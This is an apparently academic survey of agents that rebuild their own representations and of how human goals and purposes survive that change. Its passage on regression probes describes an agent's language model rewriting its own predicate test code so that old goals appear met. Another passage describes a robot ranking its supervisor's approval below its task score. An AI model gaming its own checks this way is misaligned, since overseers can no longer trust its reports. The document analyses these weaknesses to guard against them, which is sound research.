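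In the theory of telic states, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. A *telic state* is a group of distributions that the goal ranks equally. Suppose six routes lead from your home to a park. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the others form another.

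Telic states can therefore capture what happens along a route, which the start and end sets in Taxi can't. A rule about the school would split the routes, just as the wish for coffee does, but the agent makes that split only once the rule is part of its goal. It can then re-sort its original experiences if it has kept them, but if it has kept only "routes to the park", it no longer has the information it needs to make the split.

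Amir and colleagues also describe an algorithm that changes the goal to suit the agent's abilities. In their example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line, and its goal is to finish near position 2 and away from position −2. When they move the target to 2.5, the agent can no longer reach it, because it can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. The algorithm adds an intermediate state from which the agent can reach the target, and ranks this state above the agent's default behaviour but below the target.

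The target still ranks highest, so this looks like a sensible way to learn. However, the agent now prefers an outcome it was previously indifferent to, and the new state also changes which policies count as reaching the target. People who had set the original goal would want to know about both changes. The theory does not protect against either change, since its purpose is to explain how agents form their own goals.

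### The form and the meaning of a goal

To judge whether such a change matters, we can separate how an agent writes down a goal from what the goal means. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow this distinction from linguistics, where two sentences can differ in form but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, they treat reward numbers as the form (*syntax*) and the resulting ranking of policies as the meaning (*semantics*). A reward of 4.3 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward preserves the ranking of policies and therefore the goal's meaning.

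Adding intermediate rewards is riskier. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets a smaller goal, to beat the previous day's time. If the runner earns reward for each improvement but loses none for slowing down, the best strategy is to slow down and improve again repeatedly. A 1999 theorem shows how to avoid this. The extra reward has to be a difference between the scores of successive states, so that the agent loses the reward it earned for progress if it goes backwards.

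Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that some goals, defined as divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state. Abstraction can create this problem. Suppose a robot puts a medicine in the left or right cupboard, then puts the medicine's instructions in one of the two, and people want them kept together. They can reward the robot for choosing the same cupboard again only if its state records where the medicine is.

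Now suppose the robot merges "medicine on the left" and "medicine on the right" into "medicine stored". The reward can then score each choice only separately. Let m be the reward for placing the medicine and i the discounted reward for placing the instructions, with L and R for the cupboards. The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to

(m_L + i_L) + (m_R + i_R)

The totals for the two unacceptable policies, (m_L + i_R) and (m_R + i_L), add up to the same number as the totals for the two acceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

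A richer language for goals can help. Temporal logic, for example, can express rules about the order of events, such as "never cross the school square on the way to the depot". Checking this rule still requires a test for being on the school square, so the agent has to keep either a state or a grounding classifier that makes this distinction.

Abel and Ho's distinction also suggests how an engineer could check a goal after an agent has rebuilt its states. The engineer could run a set of policies in the base environment and compare how the old and new versions of the goal rank them. This would detect the reversed confidence values from the coffee example, because they would reverse the ranking, while a harmless change of scale would leave the ranking the same. The set should include policies that the agent can no longer represent. In the example with full and half-full cups, the new reward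 ranks "carry full cups slowly and the others quickly" highest, but the robot can't follow that policy because its new states don't distinguish full cups from half-full ones.

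## Working agents that build their own states, symbols and skills

Since around 1990, engineers have built agents that extend their own vocabulary. These agents differ in what they construct and in the terms people use to specify their objectives. Few designers have retested old goals after an agent's representation changed.

### Early systems

Gary Drescher's 1991 book *Made-Up Minds* describes his *schema mechanism*, a computer model of how an infant might learn about the world, based on the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget. The model starts with on/off state elements, called *items*, for things like the position of a simulated hand or a touch on it. From experience it builds *schemas*, each of which predicts the result of an action in a certain context.

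Some schemas worked only some of the time. For instance, reaching to a spot produces a touch only if something is there. If such a schema tended to keep working once it had worked, the mechanism created a *synthetic item* for the unknown condition that made it work, in this case roughly "there is an object at that spot". The item could stay on after the simulated eye had turned away, so the agent could represent an object it wasn't sensing.

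The designer assigned value to certain items, and the mechanism passed it on to other states. A state on the way to a valued item gained value while the agent was pursuing that item, and a state that was generally useful for reaching valued things gained lasting value. A synthetic item could therefore become worth pursuing without anyone assigning it a value. Drescher's agent didn't need a translation like de Blanc's, because it kept the items that carried the designer's values when it added new ones. But lasting value brings a different risk, since the agent may keep pursuing a new item that no longer leads to anything the designer wanted.

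In early work, Benjamin Kuipers and Pierce had a simulated robot learn what its own sensors meant. Kuipers later applied similar ideas to physical robots, which found places by moving to distinctive positions, such as a point equally far from several walls, and linked these places into a map. He and Joseph Modayil then had a robot discover objects. It mapped its fixed surroundings with a range sensor, treated clusters of readings that didn't fit the map as possible objects, and learned which of its actions moved them. To get such a robot to move a particular box, a person must first find out which of its learned objects is the box.

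### DREAM's stages and robot results

The European project DREAM (Deferred Restructuring of Experience in Autonomous Machines) produced the three-loop design in which redescription is the slowest loop. Doncieux and colleagues divide a robot's development into three stages. In the first, the robot builds an initial set of states and actions from raw sensor and motor values. In the second, it makes them more reliable on the same tasks, and in the third, it reorganises them for use in other tasks or by other robots. Some of this work requires the robot to move. The rest is "dreaming", in which the robot analyses stored data or practises in a model without wearing its motors.

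People give the objective as a reward signal, which the robot has to interpret. As *Open-Ended Learning* points out, the robot may also have to work out from the rewards alone when people have given it a new task. This is especially hard for a robot that rebuilds its states, because an unexpected reward could mean either that the task has changed or that the new states no longer separate rewarded situations from unrewarded ones.

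One of the project's experiments compared several state representations on a task in which a simulated arm had to touch a button placed at random on a table. The arm earned 1 for touching the button, −1 if its gripper left the camera's view, and 0 otherwise. DREAM's learned states had two parts. The researchers trained one part to reconstruct the camera image and predict reward, and the other to identify the action the arm had taken between two images, which captures the arm's own position. The results table compares these states with some alternatives after three million training steps.

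| States used for learning | Average correlation with true positions | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| True positions | 1 | 4.92 |
| DREAM's learned states | 0.72 | 4.90 |
| States trained only to reconstruct the image | 0.58 | 4.84 |
| Raw images | not applicable | 4.78 |
| Random features of the image | 0.59 | 2.17 |

The image-reconstruction states and the random features matched the true positions about equally well, yet the arm earned more than twice as much reward with one as with the other. An engineer would have had to run the task to find this difference, because the correlations alone could not predict it. The comparison was fair because the reward depended on the button and the gripper, regardless of which states the arm used.

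A second experiment changed how a Baxter robot's actions were represented. A search in simulation found about 14,500 ways for the robot to throw a ball, compared with about 1,100 from random sampling. On the real robot, 42 of 50 throws at random targets needed no correction, and the other eight succeeded after one correction. The researchers then replaced the stored list of throws with a neural network that generates new throws for any target. With obstacles in the way, the network was more likely than the list to hit the target a given number of times out of ten. This comparison tested how well the robot met an old goal after its actions were redescribed. The test was possible because success depended on where the ball landed, which the change of representation didn't affect.

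DREAM's long-term memory also records where each piece of knowledge applies. Doncieux and colleagues point out that a learned reward function may be inaccurate far from the situations in which the robot learned it, so the memory links each reward function to a region of the robot's perceptions. In an experiment with objects and baskets, one such region corresponded to "the object is within reach". A robot could use these regions to detect that a stored reward function doesn't cover its present situation. However, the researchers demonstrated the parts of DREAM separately and hadn't yet built the component that would choose which one to run.

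### From discovered goals to planning symbols

GRAIL, a robot architecture developed in Italy, finds its own goals. When the robot causes an interesting event, it stores the event as a goal and learns a skill that reproduces it. Its intrinsic motivation is to gain competence, so it practises where it can improve fastest. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* describes a pipeline that turns the finished skills into planning symbols, using a method that Konidaris and two colleagues published in 2018. People can then state goals in those symbols, and a standard planner combines the skills to reach them.

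The researchers tested the pipeline on rows of bulbs that light up when touched. In one version, the first bulb lights only if the second is off. The environment switches the bulbs off from time to time, but the robot has no skill that does so. The robot's sensors register unlit bulbs, but the method creates symbols only from the effects of skills, so it never produced a symbol for "off". As a result, the planner couldn't predict when the first bulb would light, and a person couldn't use the symbols to ask for a bulb to be off.

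This is a serious gap for safety rules, which often concern conditions the robot should leave alone. For example, a person may want a patient to stay asleep, but the robot has no skill for putting anyone to sleep.

In another version, one skill lit the first two bulbs together, but the planning model listed the second bulb as switched off. The classifier for the skill's results had used only the first bulb, which was enough to recognise success. The method had also identified the second bulb as changed by the skill, and because the results didn't include that bulb, it treated "second bulb on" as having become false. A stricter classifier that recorded the values of every changed bulb fixed the error, but in a different test it added a condition that a skill didn't need.

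The pipeline builds its symbols once, after the skills are fully reliable, so the paper doesn't test what happens to a person's goal when the robot learns another skill. *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* (2025) describes a successor, H-GRAIL, which discovers goals on a real robot, learns sequences of skills for tasks that depend on one another, and adapts when its environment changes. These goals also come from the robot, so people still have to find out which of them match what they want.

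### Agents that invent predicates

Other researchers have robots invent *predicates*, true-or-false descriptions of a scene such as "the cup is on the table". Many of these robots use *bilevel planning*, which finds a sequence of steps in terms of predicates and then works out the movements for each step. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2023), Tom Silver and colleagues generated candidate predicates by combining simple features and kept a set that made planning efficient. They supplied the predicates needed to state the goals, so the goals were defined in the same terms whatever other predicates the robot invented.

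*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead gets its candidate predicates from a language model. Each predicate is a short program that can ask a vision-language model about the robot's camera image. The agent starts with none of these candidates and adds them one at a time if they help explain what it has observed, preferring a small set. It also learns processes that continue without it, such as a jug filling under a tap, and how long they take. People supply its motor skills and a few basic predicates, including whether the robot is holding something.

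Liang and colleagues tested the agent in five simulated settings, where it had to make coffee, water plants, boil water, topple dominoes or steer a ball with fans. It trained on one or two tasks with a demonstration of each, then attempted 50 new tasks with more objects and harder goals. It solved nearly all of the coffee, domino and fan tasks and over 80 per cent of the plant-watering and water-boiling tasks, but almost none of the tasks without learning.

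Its failures at boiling water resemble the coffee robot's problem. The agent had to fill jugs and boil the water without spilling any. It learned that water spills when the tap runs with nothing under it, but not that water also spills when the jug under the tap is already full. It had a term for a spill but couldn't predict spills from full jugs. Checking that the term matched real spills would not have revealed this.

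*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no predicates. The robot has ready-made skills and can observe whether each attempt succeeds. Suppose the robot's model predicts that two attempts at stacking will both succeed, but one fails. The system then shows a pretrained model the two cases and prompts it for a predicate that distinguishes them. It does the same when a successful and a failed attempt appear to have the same effect. The system keeps a new predicate only if it helps explain all the attempts so far, so one misjudged image has little influence. Yang and colleagues used the resulting symbols to plan unfamiliar tasks in simulation and on real robots.

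People give SkillWrapper a goal as a set of detailed states, which it translates into its own predicates before planning. Konidaris's matching condition tests this translation. If people want a cup on the table and no scratch on the floor, but no predicate represents scratches, the translated goal is only "cup on the table". The system invents predicates only to explain the successes and failures of its skills, so it may not invent one for scratches if they never make a skill fail.

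### How much of the vocabulary is the agent's own

A synthetic item in Drescher's system had no name, and its meaning depended entirely on the schema that produced it. Pretrained models now supply candidate terms with human names and meanings drawn largely from human text and images. A robot that uses such a model only partly invents a private vocabulary, because the model proposes most of the terms and the robot's experience determines which ones it keeps.

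ExoPredicator needs both the language model and the scoring. The language model narrows down the possible conditions for a single process, whose number can reach 2⁵⁰, far too many to score. The scoring is needed because the language model's guesses are unreliable when the environment behaves in unusual ways.

Human-readable names make a vocabulary much easier to inspect, but they don't guarantee that its predicates are grounded correctly. In SkillWrapper, a pretrained model determines from an image whether a named predicate is true. If engineers update that model, the same name may apply to slightly different situations, even though the list of predicates hasn't changed.

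Pretrained models can also introduce goals that nobody specified. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared pairs of actions without being told the task. One pair showed the same scene, with the agent either doing nothing or trying to pick up an object. The language model favoured doing nothing, on the assumption that the task was to go somewhere. In 78.8 per cent of its answers, it referred to a goal or task it had not been given. A reward model trained on those judgements predicted further judgements with 50.2 per cent accuracy, no better than chance.

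### Deciding what is worth representing

Dai and colleagues ask how an agent should choose among candidate terms. Their answer extends *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent can control what happens next. Ordinary empowerment is high if different actions reliably lead to different states of the world. *Representational empowerment* is high if different edits to the agent's own model reliably lead to different future models:

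R(z) = the highest possible value of I(U; Z_T | Z₀ = z)

Here z is the present representation, U is a sequence of edits, and Z_T is the representation after T edits. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the edits reduces uncertainty about the result. Eight possible edits that each lead to a different model give 3 bits. But the eight models might differ only in wording, so Dai and colleagues also define a version that compares which goals the agent can achieve with each model. If the agent can achieve the same goals with all eight, this version gives 0 bits.

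To see whether people choose representations in this way, the researchers gave 70 adults an alchemy game. Each flask had a temperature, a colour and a weight, and changing one flask could affect others. Before each experiment, players chose whether to see the results on a coarse scale with two levels, a medium scale with four or a fine scale with eight. They completed four tasks, each with up to 20 experiments followed by two goals, such as bringing a flask's weight to level 3.

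Players chose the medium scale 43 per cent of the time, the fine scale 38 per cent and the coarse scale 19 per cent. Use of the medium scale rose from 35 per cent in the first task to 46 per cent in the last. Players who used it more also tended to achieve more goals, though the correlation was weak (0.24). A player who used it more than usual in one task didn't reliably do better in that task.

In the main analysis, representational empowerment predicted the choice of scale better than the rival measures did, but this result is fragile. The researchers had to reconstruct what each player believed, and across the 12 methods they tried, the typical improvement from adding representational empowerment was close to zero. Players also repeated their previous choice 67 per cent of the time. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people choose a level of detail that suits their goals than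 that they use representational empowerment to choose it.

With simulated players, the researchers could set the rule directly. Each player had to find the causal links among ten variables and was scored from 0 to 1 on both how many of the true links it found and how many of its reported links were true. Players that used representational empowerment to choose the scale and ordinary empowerment to choose the experiments scored 0.70 on new tasks. The score fell to 0.38 when they chose the scale at random, but only to 0.51 when they chose the experiments at random.

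The rule did badly when the coarse scale was the most reliable. It still chose the fine scale 91 per cent of the time and scored 0.14, while players restricted to the coarse scale scored 0.52. Dai and colleagues explain that the rule selects for control over goals, and the best scale for that may not be the one that best reveals the causal links. An agent can therefore choose a representation that looks useful for its goals but gives it a poor model of how the world works.

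### An agent that curates its symbols

The third experiment used an agent with two parts. The *Curator*, which includes a language model, proposes predicates and actions and keeps a library of the useful ones. The *Actor* carries out plans and reports what happened. The agent trained on a series of levels in BabyAI, a grid world of keys, doors and coloured objects, and in a version of the video game Zelda.

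The Curator scores a candidate by the goals it makes possible:

score = q × (total rise in success rate on goals that are now blocked) − λc

Here q estimates whether the candidate is valid, c is the penalty for keeping it, and λ is the weight on that penalty. In the experiments, c was 1 and λ was 0.5. If a candidate with q = 0.9 raises success on one blocked goal from 0 to 0.8, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the Curator can accept it. To enter the permanent library, it must also have been tried at least three times and succeeded in at least 70 per cent of its attempts. The Curator kept general actions such as "acquire a key, then proceed" and dropped ones tied to a single location, even when they worked there.

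The researchers compared it with a "Hoarder" that kept every reliable proposal. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| | Next level, before training on it | Earlier levels, after all training | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, Curator | 51 | 61 | 47 |
| BabyAI, Hoarder | 20 | 24 | 3 |
| Zelda, Curator | 24 | 51 | 48 |
| Zelda, Hoarder | 7 | 12 | 6 |

Selecting symbols clearly helped, but the Curator still failed about half the time on new levels. The results come from three runs in two simple worlds.

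One new BabyAI level required the agent to put one object next to a second and a third next to a fourth. Every method succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time because the language model had never proposed a training goal about the relative position of two objects. Even when it suggested a "next to" predicate, no goal needed it, so the predicate earned no score and the Curator dropped it. If a person later asked the agent to keep a medicine next to its instructions, the agent would lack the necessary predicate. Dai and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the best model by their measure contains only elements that affect the chosen goals. This keeps the library small but carries the same risk to later objectives as merging states for a single reward.

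### Testing old goals again

Whenever the Curator considers a change, it prepares two sets of test goals. *Positive probes* are goals that the change might make possible. *Regression probes* are goals that the agent could already achieve, and they test whether it still can, much as software engineers rerun old tests after changing a program. The agent plans for each goal with the changed model, and the Actor carries out the plan. This tests the whole route from symbols to movements, and nobody has to compare the old and new models by eye.

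This is the most direct safeguard in any of these systems against losing an old goal, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the score counts only goals that are now blocked, since only those can change from failure to success, and so misses goals that change from success to failure. Suppose a new action, "carry the cup quickly", makes three distant deliveries possible but causes a spill on a short delivery that used to go well. The score includes the three gains but not the loss. Broken goals might lower the candidate's reliability, but a requirement of 70 per cent tolerates some failures. Even a score that counted all achieved goals would rise, because the change gains three goals and loses one. For an objective that people care about, an engineer would want a single failed regression probe to block the change.

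The second weakness is that the language model can change the tests that decide whether its own probe goals have been achieved. It writes each goal using predicates that the agent already has, and each predicate comes with code, which the model can revise, that tests whether the predicate is true of an observation. Suppose the model rewrites the test for "spilled" so that it detects only dark puddles on a pale floor. The regression probe "deliver the cup with nothing spilled" will then pass even when there is coffee all over a dark floor, because the probe uses the rewritten test. Engineers could prevent this by judging old goals with the old test code, or by checking the revised code against recorded events that people have labelled.

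The scores for earlier levels in the table don't have this second weakness, because the game itself determined whether the agent had succeeded. They also show that later learning can help with old goals. After the agent learned a predicate for unlocked doors, it could state more precisely when some earlier actions would work, and it did better on an earlier level. By contrast, WorldCoder, a system that writes its world model as program code, saw its score on one level fall from about 69 per cent to about 10 per cent after training on two more, because later edits had broken code that it needed. The Hoarder used the same reliability checks as the Curator, so its poor results show that selecting symbols helps but don't measure how much the regression probes contributed.

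### Judging whether a self-built model is adequate

A regression probe can find faults only in goals that somebody thought to include. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis on robots whose behaviour people can check, considers how a robot might recognise that its model is missing something a decision depends on. Proving that a plan is correct doesn't show whether anything is missing, because the proof applies only within the model. A plan can fully satisfy a specification that is wrong or names the wrong object.

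Quartey counts a fact as relevant if it could affect what an instruction means, whether the robot can carry it out, or what the outcome is, even if the instruction doesn't mention it. A robot told to move a book to a sofa may identify both correctly and still need to know that something is blocking its grip. Quartey therefore recommends keeping the original observations, or a detailed model of the scene, and building a smaller model for each task. If the smaller model proves inadequate, the robot can go back for the missing details, provided it observed them.

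Repeated failure is one sign of an inadequate model. If the robot can't find a way to grasp the book, it could inspect the surrounding area. If an action keeps having unexpected results, one predicate may be covering situations that call for different behaviour. The robot should also distinguish between not having seen an obstacle and having looked and found none. Quartey suggests testing these abilities with tasks that leave out a relevant object, hide a condition or change the instruction. After a robot gains a new skill, engineers should test new combinations of its skills and retest the tasks it could already do.

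These are proposals for future work. In the thesis's experiments with learned skills, people supplied the predicates, and the skills learned to predict them along with the robot's movements. In one simulated demonstration, a door closed while the agent was aligning a block. The agent could recover because its designers had given it a predicate for the door, which registered the change. It made a new plan, reopened the door and finished the task.

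Quartey also warns that parts of a robot can agree because they share a mistake. If the robot has identified the wrong object, its instructions, skill and updated map may all agree. The same could happen when one pretrained model both names a predicate and judges whether it is true. A measurement that doesn't depend on that model, such as where a ball landed or whether the floor is wet, is much better evidence that the robot has achieved the goal.

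## Robots that learn freely under a stated human purpose

GRAIL finds its own goals, and people then have to search those goals for any that match what they want. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024), a person instead starts by stating what the robot is for, without knowing where it will work or what it will learn. The robot then uses that statement to focus its exploration. The paper's 2025 version has "the autonomy-alignment problem" in its title.

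They worry that a robot driven by intrinsic motivation will pursue anything interesting. In a bare laboratory there is little to learn, so its skills will probably include the ones a user later asks for. A house offers much more to learn, so the robot may spread its time too thinly to master anything useful. It may also search someone's bag, break a fragile object or enter a forbidden room. The work is part of PILLAR-Robots, a European project. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project aims to make robots more autonomous while leading them to knowledge that real applications need.

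### Purposes, desires and goals

The framework has three levels. At the human level, a *purpose* is what a designer or user wants, such as fruit sorted into different containers. At the robot level, a *desire* is the robot's internal version of a purpose. Some desires are *needs*, which the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting people. Others are *missions*, which the robot learns from its users once it is running.

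The third level is the *domain*, the robot's surroundings and its body. Purposes and desires don't depend on the domain, but the states that satisfy them do. In one home, sorted fruit might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case. In another, it might mean apples in a pot and pears on a plate. Baldassarre and colleagues call these sets of world states *state-goals*.

By this definition, a robot that gets a new gripper enters a new domain, and its desires should carry over. If it instead rebuilds its state representation, it stays in the same domain but changes the middle level, whose functions the formalism treats as fixed.

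### Two routes from the world to a purpose

A person describes what they care about in a *purpose space*. If they want apples in a basket on the table, the dimensions of this space might be the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. A utility function u_P assigns a utility to each point p in the space. The purpose, P*, is the set of points whose utility is not zero. Negative utilities mark an *avoidance purpose*, such as not breaking things.

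The robot has a mission space with points m. An alignment function α links each mission point to a point in the purpose space. It determines which points belong to the mission, M*, and what they are worth:

M* = {m : α(m) is in P*}

u_M(m) = u_P(α(m))

The second line is the *inherited utility*. It has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, except that a person's terms replace the agent's old model.

Neither line mentions the world. The person and the robot each reach their own space through their senses:

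- Person: world state → what the person observes → purpose point p
- Robot: world state → what the robot observes → mission point m → α(m)

Under *triangular alignment*, the purpose and the desire correspond to the same world states in every domain. Baldassarre and colleagues accept that a partial match may still serve the user well. They suggest measuring the overlap, weighted by utility, but don't supply a measure.

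One example is the purpose "one to three fruits in a container", which means apples in a basket in the first domain and pears in a carry-bag in the second. Let p be the number of fruits in the container, with a utility of 1 when p is 1, 2 or 3 and 0 otherwise. The robot also counts fruit, so α(m) = m.

In another case, the map from the robot's observations to its mission space changes. The robot has learned that shape is a good guide to how things roll and stack, and after redescription it counts round objects where it used to count fruit. It still counts its apples, which are round, but no longer counts its pears.

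| World state | Person's count | Utility to the person | Robot's count before | Robot's count after | Robot's utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First domain: two apples in the basket | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second domain: two pears in the bag | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second domain: two tennis balls in the bag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The alignment function is unchanged, since a 2 in the robot's space still corresponds to a 2 in the person's. The utilities are also unchanged and M* still consists of 1, 2 and 3, so nothing is wrong by the definition of a mission. The failure is in the link from the robot's observations to its mission space, and we can detect it only by comparing world states. The comparison must include the second domain, because the robot still passes every test with apples.

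A new α can't repair this, because the robot now represents both apples and tennis balls as 2. If the robot had merely started storing its count as 10 − m, the new function α(m) = 10 − m would restore the match. A new α can work only if the rebuilt representation still keeps the distinction, even under different labels.

Finding α is a separate problem. Baldassarre and colleagues write the formalism from the viewpoint of an outside observer who can see both the person's representations and the robot's. A real user can see neither and can only judge whether the robot ends up with fruit in the bag.

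### Getting a purpose into the robot

Baldassarre and colleagues call this the *purpose-desire alignment problem* and suggest three approaches. The designer can build the purpose in as a need. The robot can infer a mission from examples of states that fulfil the purpose in a few domains. Or the person and the robot can share one representational space, though natural language may be the only candidate. If both represent the purpose as the sentence "fruit in a container", α is trivial, but they warn that the person and the robot may still ground the words differently, as the robot with the tennis balls does.

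Success also depends on how much the person asks for. Some users are satisfied if the robot can reliably reach at least one state that fulfils the purpose. Others want it to reliably reach every such state, because they will choose among them later. A prohibition is even harder to satisfy, since the robot has to recognise forbidden states it has never visited.

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) uses three language models to turn a user's request into drives for a robot. The first discusses the request with the user until the user confirms the model's interpretation. The second breaks the agreed purpose into weighted missions. The third writes a *drive* for each mission, a formula that should fall to zero only when the robot has fulfilled that mission.

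The experiments covered three purposes, each with 15 vague requests such as "Place the apples where they belong", some with a picture of the intended result. After dialogue, the agreed description came close in wording to an ideal one, with or without a picture. Pictures mainly shortened the dialogue, from an average of 4.5 rounds of questions to 3. Similar wording is weak evidence of understanding, though, because a description that swapped "left" and "right" would probably score almost as well. An expert's check of the resulting formulas is more informative. In that check, the system did very well at sorting cylinders by colour, but 6 of its 15 attempts for stacking them by size failed.

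Most failures began with a purpose that was still ambiguous. Repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when the purpose was clear, but often produced different ones when it was not. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest using this disagreement as a signal to ask the user again, which takes few resources and needs no access to the robot's internals.

The drives for putting a red apple on the right of the table and a green one on the left were

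D_red = max(0, 0.5 − x_red)

D_green = max(0, x_green − 0.5)

where x is an apple's position across the table. These are easy to read, and a person can spot their gaps. For instance, an apple that has rolled off the right-hand edge also satisfies the first formula, if the robot still registers its position.

They are also tied to the robot's present variables. Suppose x runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and the robot later switches to a scale from −1 to 1. The x value of an apple slightly right of centre changes from 0.6 to 0.2. If this is the green apple, which is on the wrong side, its drive falls from 0.1 to 0 and the robot leaves it there. The red apple's drive would rise from 0 to 0.3 at the same spot, even though it is already where it should be.

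The agreed purpose is written as a sentence, so an engineer could translate it again after the change, using a new description of the robot's variables. This requires someone to be able to describe those variables. "Position across the table, from −1 to 1" is easy to put into a prompt, but the seventeenth number in a learned latent representation may have no description.

### Finding goals and choosing between desires

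Once the robot has a mission, it must find states that satisfy that mission in whatever environment it is in. This is the *purpose-goal grounding problem*. Baldassarre and colleagues give the example of a robot that detects two apples, two pears and two containers, checks that its mission concerns these kinds of things, and imagines an arrangement that would fulfil the mission.

They also describe a longer scenario that includes redescription. A robot has a need for smiling company, a need for energy and an empty mission. It makes eight trips through two simple grid worlds and then analyses the record offline. It discovers that people smile at it by day but not at night, when they are asleep. It also discovers that recharging satisfies its energy need only when the battery is low. The user then gives it its first mission, to visit people during the day.

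Baldassarre and colleagues expect such redescription to make purposes easier to interpret. This seems right, because a robot that already separates day from night has the distinction its mission needs. But in the scenario, the robot receives the mission after redescribing its experience. The scenario doesn't cover the harder case, in which a robot already has the mission and then merges day with night because some other distinction has become more useful.

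The scenario shows how much a short purpose can leave out. The robot keeps visiting people at night because its mission rewards daytime visits and doesn't cover other visits. The user adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of 1 for recharging at night. On its last trip, the robot makes a night visit and recharges, for a total of −9.

Adding up the numbers lets the robot trade one desire against another. If a route past a sleeping person led to eleven rewards of 1, the total would be positive and the robot would have reason to take it. The framework also allows a strict hierarchy, in which the robot must satisfy certain desires, such as not hurting people, before any others affect its behaviour. Choosing between these schemes is the problem of *arbitration*. When circumstances change, for example because children are present, Baldassarre and colleagues advise changing a desire's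 priority and leaving its utility function alone. Keeping what a desire means separate from how urgent it is also makes the robot easier to check.

Arbitration matters even in the small apple task. The full set of formulas also includes a drive to hold each apple, which rises again as soon as the robot puts that apple down. The four drives can therefore never all be zero at once, so by the formulas alone the robot would never finish. The weights, which increase from 0.2 for the first mission to 0.8 for the last, are meant to move the robot on to the next step.

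Earlier work let a robot adjust such weights for itself. In *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021) gave a Baxter robot three drives: to assemble parts, to obtain a human supervisor's gesture of approval, and to have enough light for its cameras. Each drive started with a weight of 0.5. Every 500 time steps, the robot could try new weights, and it kept them if its overall performance improved. For the first 20 of 40 trials, it only had to assemble parts. After that, it also had to show them to the supervisor.

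The robot adapted to the change. Romero and colleagues concluded that whether it behaved correctly depended on the order of the weights, not their exact sizes. This single experiment used drives that were either satisfied or not, so it gives little idea of how the method would handle drives that can be partly satisfied. The robot was also free to rank human approval below assembly whenever that improved its score. For a safety need, a designer would want to fix its rank and let the robot tune only the rest.

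### A test with three cubes

In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) tested whether a purpose makes free exploration more useful. They built on LEXA, an open-ended learner with a world model. LEXA explores by seeking situations where several predictors disagree about what will happen next, and it practises reaching goals given as images.

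A simulated arm stood among a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. The user told it aloud to "learn to manipulate blue objects", or green ones in other runs. An object detector listed what was on the table, and a language model picked the relevant items. The arm then started each attempt near a relevant cube. Its reward had three equal parts: LEXA's original signal, a reward for bringing the gripper within 15 centimetres of the cube, and one for lifting the cube at least 5 centimetres.

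The robot learned without knowing which tasks it would face. Cartoni and colleagues then gave it 24 goal images. Six showed postures of the arm, two showed it reaching for a cube, eight showed a cube pushed to a new place, and eight showed a cube placed in a box. They trained each version three times, except plain LEXA, which they trained nine times. They also compared it with their own reconstruction of ALAN, a successor to LEXA in which the robot starts near objects and tries to change its surroundings.

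The focused robots clearly did better than both of the others on goals that involved the cube named in the purpose. They learned to put it in a box, while the others made no progress on this. The focused robots did worse on goals with the second cube and about as well on postures. A third cube, which was red, was a distractor throughout and was not part of any goal.

Part of the gain is unsurprising, because a robot rewarded for lifting a cube has already practised much of what it needs to put the cube in a box. The improvement in pushing is more interesting, since no reward targeted pushing. The reconstructed ALAN also started near objects, so a good starting position alone doesn't explain the difference. But the test was small, with three runs per version in one simulated scene, and it changed the rewards and the choice of starting object at the same time.

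The test doesn't show that a purpose survives when a robot rebuilds its representation. The robot's world model changes as it learns, but the robot never has to find "blue object" among its own variables, because the language model and the detector identify the object from outside the part that develops. The language model determines what the purpose refers to, and the detector, which the researchers trained separately on the same simulated scene, locates it.

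For a household robot this may be good engineering, because the purpose keeps its meaning however the world model changes. But it limits purposes to things the detector can recognise, and a blue cube is very easy to recognise. The two models that evaluate closeness and lifting are also applied to futures that the world model generates. Cartoni and colleagues could therefore make the test harder by freezing those two models, letting the world model keep changing, and checking whether they still respond to the right cube.

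### How much freedom to leave

The losses on the other cube are the clearest drawback of focusing a robot. An owner who says "blue" and later asks for green has a worse robot than an owner who said nothing. Open-ended learning prepares a robot for tasks that nobody foresaw, and giving it any purpose sacrifices some of that preparation. But time for exploration is limited, and the unfocused robots in the test gained a little skill at many things without ever learning to put any cube in a box. Whether to focus a robot depends on how well people can say in advance what kind of task they will want, and a broad purpose, such as handling toys, requires much less foresight than a specific goal.

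Safety is a separate reason for constraint. *Position* (2026) argues that open-ended agents bring distinct dangers, including loss of predictability, emergent misalignment and difficulty keeping control, and that safety must therefore come before deployment. But a laboratory can't reproduce a society, and van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, including Duro and Doncieux, argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) that some effects of these robots will appear only once people live with them. They propose introducing the robots in stages, with public trials before private use and the option to stop at each stage.

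They also doubt that any set of values would be enough. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. A short list leaves too much open, while a long one contains conflicts. Values also change over time, and engineers may not be able to convey them fully to the machine. They conclude that complete alignment is impossible and that incidents will keep happening.

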